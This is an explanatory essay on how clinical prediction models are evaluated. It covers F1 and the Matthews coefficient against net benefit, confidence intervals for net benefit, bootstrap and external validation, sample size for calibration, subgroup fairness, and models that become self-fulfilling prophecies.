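The distorted version has higher accuracy than the true probabilities because, at a nominal threshold of 10%, it flags only people whose real risk is at least 50%. That rule maximizes accuracy but is a bad one for a doctor who wants to act at 10%. Based on a calculation from the published averages, it finds about a third of the people with the event, compared with about 97% for the true probabilities. Labelling everybody low risk would also be more accurate than using the true probabilities, with an accuracy of about 0.70. At this threshold, though, even perfect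 knowledge of the risks adds very little to the net benefit of intervening in everybody, which is about 0.227.

F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. The overview criticises F1 mainly for leaving out the true negatives. This criticism looks weaker than the overview suggests, because the net benefit formula has no true negatives either. The overview answers that the weight on a false positive in net benefit already compares it with a true negative, which is fair. But the number of people without the event is fixed in a given dataset, so each extra false positive means one fewer true negative. F1 also falls when false positives rise, so the better objection is to how much it falls.

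*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. For a model that can reach 0.82, this means flagging only patients with a risk of at least 41%, so flagging women with a risk of 11% predictably lowered ADNEX's F1. A better model would have a higher threshold, even though a missed cancer would be just as harmful.

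The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other patients. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a probability of 10%. Flagging it maximizes F1 if it has the highest probability in its batch. But if everyone else in a large batch has a probability of 50%, the best threshold is about one third, and the case is not flagged. It would be absurd for a woman's decision about surgery to depend on the other patients in her batch.

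Their result also conflicts with the overview's claim that F1 becomes semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. Suppose 50 people have a real risk of 60%, 200 have a risk of 10%, and 750 have no risk, so the prevalence is 5%. At a 5% threshold, a model with the correct probabilities flags the first 250 people, including all 50 who have the event, for an F1 of 0.33. A model that wrongly gives the group of 200 a risk of 4% flags only the first 50 people, 30 of whom have the event, for an F1 of 0.60. Because the incorrect model scores higher, F1 is improper at this threshold too.

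A coincidence probably hid this in the overview's simulation. The true model's F1 was 0.563 at the prevalence threshold, and half of that is 0.28, close to the prevalence of 0.304. The claim holds for balanced accuracy and the Youden index. The mistake makes the overview's assessment of F1 too lenient, and the advice against using F1 still stands.

### The case for the Matthews coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient has stronger support. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), Chicco and Jurman agree that accuracy and F1 can be far too flattering on imbalanced data. They prefer the Matthews coefficient because it is high only when a model does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Their article *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) proposes it as the standard measure for binary classification.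 *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting and assessing clinical AI, also recommends it for imbalanced data.

The Matthews correlation coefficient may well be the best single-number summary of the four cells, and the overview cites work to that effect, but it treats the two kinds of error alike. If ADNEX's 164 unnecessary operations and 20 missed cancers became 20 unnecessary operations and 164 missed cancers, the coefficient would still be 0.625, and accuracy and F1 wouldn't change either. In the original data, ADNEX has a higher net benefit than surgery for everybody (0.443 against 0.428). In the swapped version, where 578 women have cancer, it has a lower one (0.461 against 0.607). Because all three measures are the same in both cases, they can't show whether a hospital should use the model.

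The two sides may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jurman also co-wrote the editorial in which Cabitza and colleagues ask for clinically meaningful thresholds, calibration and analyses of decision utility.

### One number for a range of thresholds

Decision curves are hard to use when two models' curves cross, or when someone needs a single score to choose between many models. Flores and colleagues propose a bounded version of the Brier score for these cases. The ordinary Brier score is, up to a constant, the average harm from a model's errors over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, including many that no doctor would use. The bounded version averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. To compute it, one replaces every predicted probability outside the range with the nearest end of the range, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect predictions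 would get after the same adjustment.

They tested it on four models for deciding who should take tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, where recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had tuned to a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others). It had the best score within the recommended range (0.000545 against 0.000662), so the choice of model depended on whether thresholds outside that range were counted.

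*The continuous net benefit* (2026) proposes another summary over a range of decisions, to complement decision curves. Neither proposal contradicts the overview, which recommends a measure of clinical utility "such as" net benefit. A single average hides where in the range a model performs well, so the decision curve still seems worth reporting.

### Confidence intervals for net benefit

Van Calster and colleagues want confidence intervals for performance measures where possible, except for measures of clinical utility such as net benefit. Their preprint still gives intervals for net benefit (0.411 to 0.475 for ADNEX), but they object in a footnote that such intervals contradict the principles of decision analysis.

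Vickers and colleagues, all four of whom also co-wrote the overview, make the fullest argument for this position. Suppose a traveller can take one of two buses to the station, and the estimated chance of catching the train is 70% with the first and 67% with the second. The difference is far from statistically significant. The traveller should still take the first bus because waiting for more data isn't an option, and the same reasoning applies to a doctor with a patient in the room.

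They also show that requiring statistical significance can demand very large studies. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.76 avoids a net 9 biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10%, but the confidence interval for its advantage over biopsying everyone just includes zero. A study with reasonable power to rule out zero would need four or five times as many men at that threshold, and about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would not be enough.

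Vickers once took a milder view. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), he and three colleagues proposed bootstrap intervals for the difference in net benefit at a few key thresholds. In 2019, Kathleen Kerr, another co-author of the overview, and two colleagues argued that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, particularly where current practice is to treat nobody. The preprint's footnote cites their article to support the opposite view, presumably by mistake.

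The bus argument is convincing for a doctor who has to act today and has both options available, but less so for a hospital deciding whether to install a model. The standard formula for net benefit leaves out the cost of software and training unless someone adds it, so it matters to the hospital whether a gain of 0.0144 is certain or might really be 0.001. Vickers and colleagues accept that uncertainty matters for deciding whether to do more research, and suggest reporting the probability that the model is the best of the available strategies. That would probably be more useful to the hospital than an interval around the model's own net benefit. ADNEX's interval includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating on everybody, but both values rise and fall with the number of cancers in the sample, so the overlap is weak evidence about the difference between them.

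Van Smeden has co-written papers on both sides of the debate over confidence intervals for net benefit. In part 3 of the BMJ series, which he and Van Calster co-wrote, Riley and colleagues include the precision of net benefit among their criteria for sample size. For a covid-19 model, they aim for a confidence interval no wider than 0.2 around the standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by prevalence), which requires 38 people at a threshold of 10% and 407 at 30%. Researchers can defensibly plan for precision and still ignore the interval when choosing a treatment, since planning a study is a decision about research. It is harder to see why they should leave the interval out of their results after choosing a sample size to make it narrow.

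## Choosing the data for a fair test: validation and sample size in the BMJ series

Even a well-chosen measure misleads if researchers calculate it on the wrong data. The easiest data to use are from the patients on whom they developed the model, but overfitting usually makes the model's performance on these patients (its apparent performance) better than its performance on new ones.

For part 1 of the BMJ series, Collins and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They used data from CRASH-2, a trial in 20,207 trauma patients with serious bleeding, of whom 3,089 died in hospital within 28 days. (The article's text calls them heart-attack patients, apparently by mistake.) Their logistic regression models used 14 variables to predict death. Four were real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a score for level of consciousness), and the other ten were noise unrelated to the outcome.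 For each of several sample sizes between 200 and 10,000, they drew 500 samples, developed a model on each and calculated its c statistic (the AUROC) on the same patients used to develop it.

A model developed on all 20,207 patients had a c statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent c statistic ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 and was much too high on average. A sample of 200 contains only about 31 deaths, roughly two per predictor, so some of the noise will match the deaths by chance. In very large samples, this overestimation practically disappeared.

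### The case against random splits

Collins and colleagues advise against the usual approach of developing the model on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest. When they split their samples 70:30, a sample of 200 left 140 patients for development and 60 for testing, with about nine deaths among the 60. The c statistics in the test sets varied widely and tended to fall below 0.815.

Part of that shortfall is real, because a model developed on 140 patients predicts worse than one developed on 20,207. This is another reason not to split the data, since the 60 patients held out for testing could have improved the model and were too few to test it reliably.

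In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg describes an extreme case in which a study of 54 patients with leukaemia used 44 to develop a model of relapse and ten to test it. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model gave all three higher estimates than the other seven. All 21 pairs of a patient who relapsed and one who did not were therefore in the right order, and the c statistic was 1. If one of the three had received the lowest estimate of the ten, the c statistic would have been 0.67.

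Splitting a very large dataset does little harm but is unnecessary, because apparent performance is then close to true performance. Splitting also tempts researchers to keep re-splitting the data until the result looks good.

Collins and colleagues allow an exception for models so complex that refitting them hundreds of times is impractical, such as deep learning models, and for datasets that privacy rules keep apart. In these cases, both the development and test sets should be very large. Van Smeden's own 2022 study of class imbalance corrections used an 80/20 split, although it aimed to compare methods, not to produce a model for patients.

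### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which uses every patient for both development and testing. It estimates optimism, the amount by which apparent performance overstates the model's actual performance.

1. Develop the model on all the patients and calculate its apparent performance.
2. Draw patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and about 37% not at all.
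3. Develop another model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every modelling step, including any selection of predictors.
4. Calculate that model's performance on the bootstrap sample and on the original data. The first value minus the second is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times or more, and average the results.
6. Subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance in step 1.

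Suppose the apparent c statistic is 0.88, and the bootstrap models average 0.90 on their own samples but 0.81 on the original data. The optimism is 0.09, so the corrected c statistic is 0.79. The method works because a bootstrap sample resembles the original data roughly as the original data resemble the wider population. In the CRASH-2 experiment, bootstrapping gave estimates closer to 0.815 than splitting did.

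The same procedure corrects the calibration slope, which researchers can then use to adjust the model. If the corrected slope is 0.8, for example, they can multiply the model's coefficients by 0.8 to make its estimates less extreme. Cross-validation, which splits the data into five or ten groups and tests on each in turn, often performs about as well as this procedure.

A bootstrap corrects only for the steps that researchers repeat in each bootstrap sample. If they first searched the whole dataset for predictors associated with death, and bootstrapped only what they did afterwards, the corrected performance estimate would still be too high. A test set that nobody has looked at avoids this problem, which is probably the best argument for splitting a large enough dataset.

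### Leaving out one region at a time

Bootstrapping estimates performance in the population that supplied the data, but it doesn't show whether performance differs between the hospitals or regions within it. Researchers can check this with internal-external cross-validation. They develop the final model on all the data, then repeat the development with one region left out, test the resulting model on that region, and do the same for every other region.

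Collins and colleagues illustrate this with the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that an adult in hospital with covid-19 will need ventilation or critical care, or will die. The data covered 74,944 people in nine UK regions. The c statistic was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region, with a pooled estimate of 0.76.

In part 3, Riley and colleagues describe the same study differently, with 66,705 people for development and a separate 8,239 from London for validation. These add up to 74,944, so the model's developers seem to have kept the London data for validation instead of using all the data for development. Either way, discrimination barely varied within the UK.

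That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the regions shared a health system and a period of the pandemic. The Wang model, which predicts deaths in hospital from covid-19, had a similar pooled c statistic of 0.77 across 24 cohorts from 16 countries. But the c statistic expected in a new setting ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, and calibration varied far more. The expected ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one place and only about half as many in another.

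### When to ask for external validation

External validation means testing an existing model, unchanged, on data from another place, time or setting. Some journals refuse to publish a new model without it. Collins and colleagues call this policy outdated and misinformed, because it encourages authors to add a quick test on whatever data they can find, or to present a split of their own data as external. Immediate external validation may not be necessary if the development data are large and represent the intended patients, and the internal validation is sound.

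Most models need a separate validation later, because few development datasets are good enough to make it unnecessary. Collins and colleagues want one for each population in which doctors intend to use the model, preferably by independent researchers. In part 2, Riley and colleagues explain what data this requires. UK Biobank, for example, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so it cannot show how a model performs in younger or older patients. The timing of measurements matters too, so a test of a model for use before surgery must not rely on information that doctors obtain during the operation.

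External validation that is left for later may never be done. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that journals show little interest in validation studies and that developers have little reason to publish bad results. Their advice would work better if journals that stopped requiring external validation of new models also became more willing to publish independent tests.

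### Variation between hospitals and over time

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three arguments that even a good external validation is only a snapshot of a model's performance. Van Smeden is the last of the four authors.

Patients differ between hospitals. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at oncology centres had cancer, compared with 10% at other centres. Every model tested had a higher c statistic at the oncology centres. Discrimination also tends to be worse where patients are more alike, because their risks are harder to tell apart.

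Measurements differ as well. One deep learning model detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c statistic of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, weight and other characteristics, the c statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched them on the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. The model had apparently learned a lot about how the hospital handled suspected fractures, which might differ at another hospital.

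Patients and treatments also change over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By 2011, it predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. The c statistic, which measures discrimination, showed no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem.

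In a follow-up on cardiovascular models, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, put a number on the variation in AUROC. They analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models, about half of which had only one. For a typical model, the true AUROC varied between settings with a standard deviation (τ) of about 0.05. If *s* is the standard error of the pooled AUROC, the 95% range for a new setting is:

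pooled AUROC ± 1.96 × √(*s*² + τ²)

More validations make *s* smaller but do not change τ. With τ at 0.05, the range never becomes narrower than about ±0.1, however many studies researchers do.

Their main example is CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the pooled estimate was 0.69 and the range for a new setting was 0.5 to 0.89, or from useless to very good. CRUSADE is an unusually unstable model, though, with a τ of 0.09. Using the average τ of 0.055, the formula gives a range of about 0.70 to 0.94 from the first validation, and five of the eight later results fell below that range.

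The study, published in 2025 as *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers only cardiovascular models and only discrimination, which usually varies less than calibration. A 2026 review, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reports an even wider range for a new setting, 0.660 to 0.983, around a pooled AUROC of 0.913. But the review pooled different models, so its range does not show how much a single model's AUROC varies.

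In 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation with recurring local validation. The evidence on variation supports testing locally. In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues also recommend that a hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and consider monitoring and updating it afterwards. It is less clear that local tests can replace external ones. A hospital has to decide which models are worth testing, and results from elsewhere are the obvious guide. Many hospitals would also struggle to find enough patients for a local test.

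### How many patients a validation needs

The old rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. In part 3, Riley and colleagues illustrate the problem with small studies by simulating 100 validations of the ISARIC 4C model, each with 100 patients, and assuming that the model was perfectly calibrated. Where the model's estimates were below 5%, the calibration curves showed observed risks anywhere from 0% to about 30%. A researcher with only one such dataset could easily conclude that a perfectly calibrated model was poorly calibrated.

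Riley and colleagues propose calculating the sample size for each measure separately and taking the largest. The researcher has to assume a proportion of events, a c statistic, a level of calibration and a distribution of estimated risks, usually from the development study. For a new validation of ISARIC 4C, they assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate, that the c statistic would be 0.77 and that the model would be well calibrated. They then chose how wide a 95% confidence interval they would accept.

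- For the c statistic, a width of 0.1 requires 347 patients, 149 of them with the event.
- For the ratio of observed to expected events, a width of 0.22 requires 423 patients (182 events).
- For the calibration slope, a width of 0.3 requires 949 patients (408 events).

The study therefore needs 949 patients. A study designed around the c statistic alone would need only about a third as many, which is too few to assess calibration properly.

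The Stata command printed in the article sets the width for the observed-to-expected ratio at 0.12, but the text gives 0.22, so anyone who copies the command should check it first. The standard formula gives the published 423 patients with 0.22, but about 1,400 with 0.12, in which case this ratio would determine the required sample size instead of the slope.

Because a width of 0.3 for a slope means little to most people, Riley and colleagues also simulated the calibration curves that studies of different sizes would produce.

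| Patients | Events | Basis for the size | Spread of the curves at most estimated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | Old rule | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | Old rule for curves | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | Slope interval 0.3 wide | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | Slope interval 0.2 wide | 5 to 10 points |

Going from 949 to 2,137 patients more than doubles the work for a small gain, so they settle on 949. That number is specific to this model. If patients' risks were more alike than assumed, estimating the slope would require a larger sample. In the ADNEX data, by contrast, the confidence interval for the slope was only 0.22 wide with 894 women, probably because ADNEX's estimates are more spread out.

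### Checking subgroups

Collins and colleagues expect researchers to check performance separately by sex, ethnic group and other important characteristics where the data allow. This requires many more patients. If a group makes up a tenth of the population and its risks are distributed like everyone else's, estimating its calibration slope as precisely as in the ISARIC example would take about 9,490 patients in total.

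Fairness studies rarely look at calibration. The review *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found 184 studies that compared groups on performance measures such as accuracy or true positive rates, but only nine that considered calibration. The choice of fairness criterion matters because many criteria are mathematically incompatible, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. They focus on calibration within subgroups, but say that the right criterion depends on the clinical use.

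A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 20%, and doctors treat at 10% or above. In group A, 800 of 1,000 people have a 5% risk and 200 have a 20% risk. In group B, the numbers are reversed. Doctors treat 40 of the 80 people in group A who have the event, so sensitivity is 50%. In group B, they treat 160 of 170, so sensitivity is 94%.

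Two people with the same risk get the same treatment whichever group they belong to, but the model is unfair to group A if fairness means equal sensitivity. To equalise sensitivity, doctors would have to treat people in group A at 5% risk or leave people in group B untreated at 20%. Calibration within each group therefore seems the better starting point for a model that guides treatment, provided the outcome data are equally reliable for both groups.

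### When predictions change the outcome

All these tests compare predictions with patients' outcomes. Once doctors act on the predictions, the model affects those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can then harm patients while its discrimination stays the same or improves. Van Amsterdam works at the same Utrecht centre as van Smeden.

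Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It develops a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help.

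Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, because radiotherapy made no difference to them, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do. Twenty more people die, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

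A model's AUROC can also fall because the model helps patients. If doctors use its predictions to give an effective preventive drug to the patients at highest risk, those patients' risk moves closer to that of other patients, and the AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only discrimination might therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one.

A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome, and so was useless for treatment decisions. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the calibration error shows whether the new policy helped or harmed patients.

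In practice, something else has usually changed. EuroSCORE predicted far more deaths than occurred in 2011, but better surgical care is a more likely explanation than any benefit from the model.

The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no predictor and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical. But the harm does not depend on extreme assumptions, because it also occurred with ordinary treatment effects in the paper's simulations.

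They consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) estimate the size of such a trial for PHREND, a model that helps choose treatments for multiple sclerosis. Detecting a rise in treatment success from 65% to 70% would require 1,380 patients per group and could take four years. The standard formula for randomising individual patients gives the same number. A trial that randomised doctors would normally need more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

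Van Calster and colleagues state in the overview that they did not address prediction under hypothetical interventions, which means estimating what would happen to a patient with and without a given treatment. The hospital in the radiotherapy example needed such estimates. Net benefit would not have supplied them, because it assigns the same benefit to every true positive, but the benefit of radiotherapy depended on how fast the tumour was growing.
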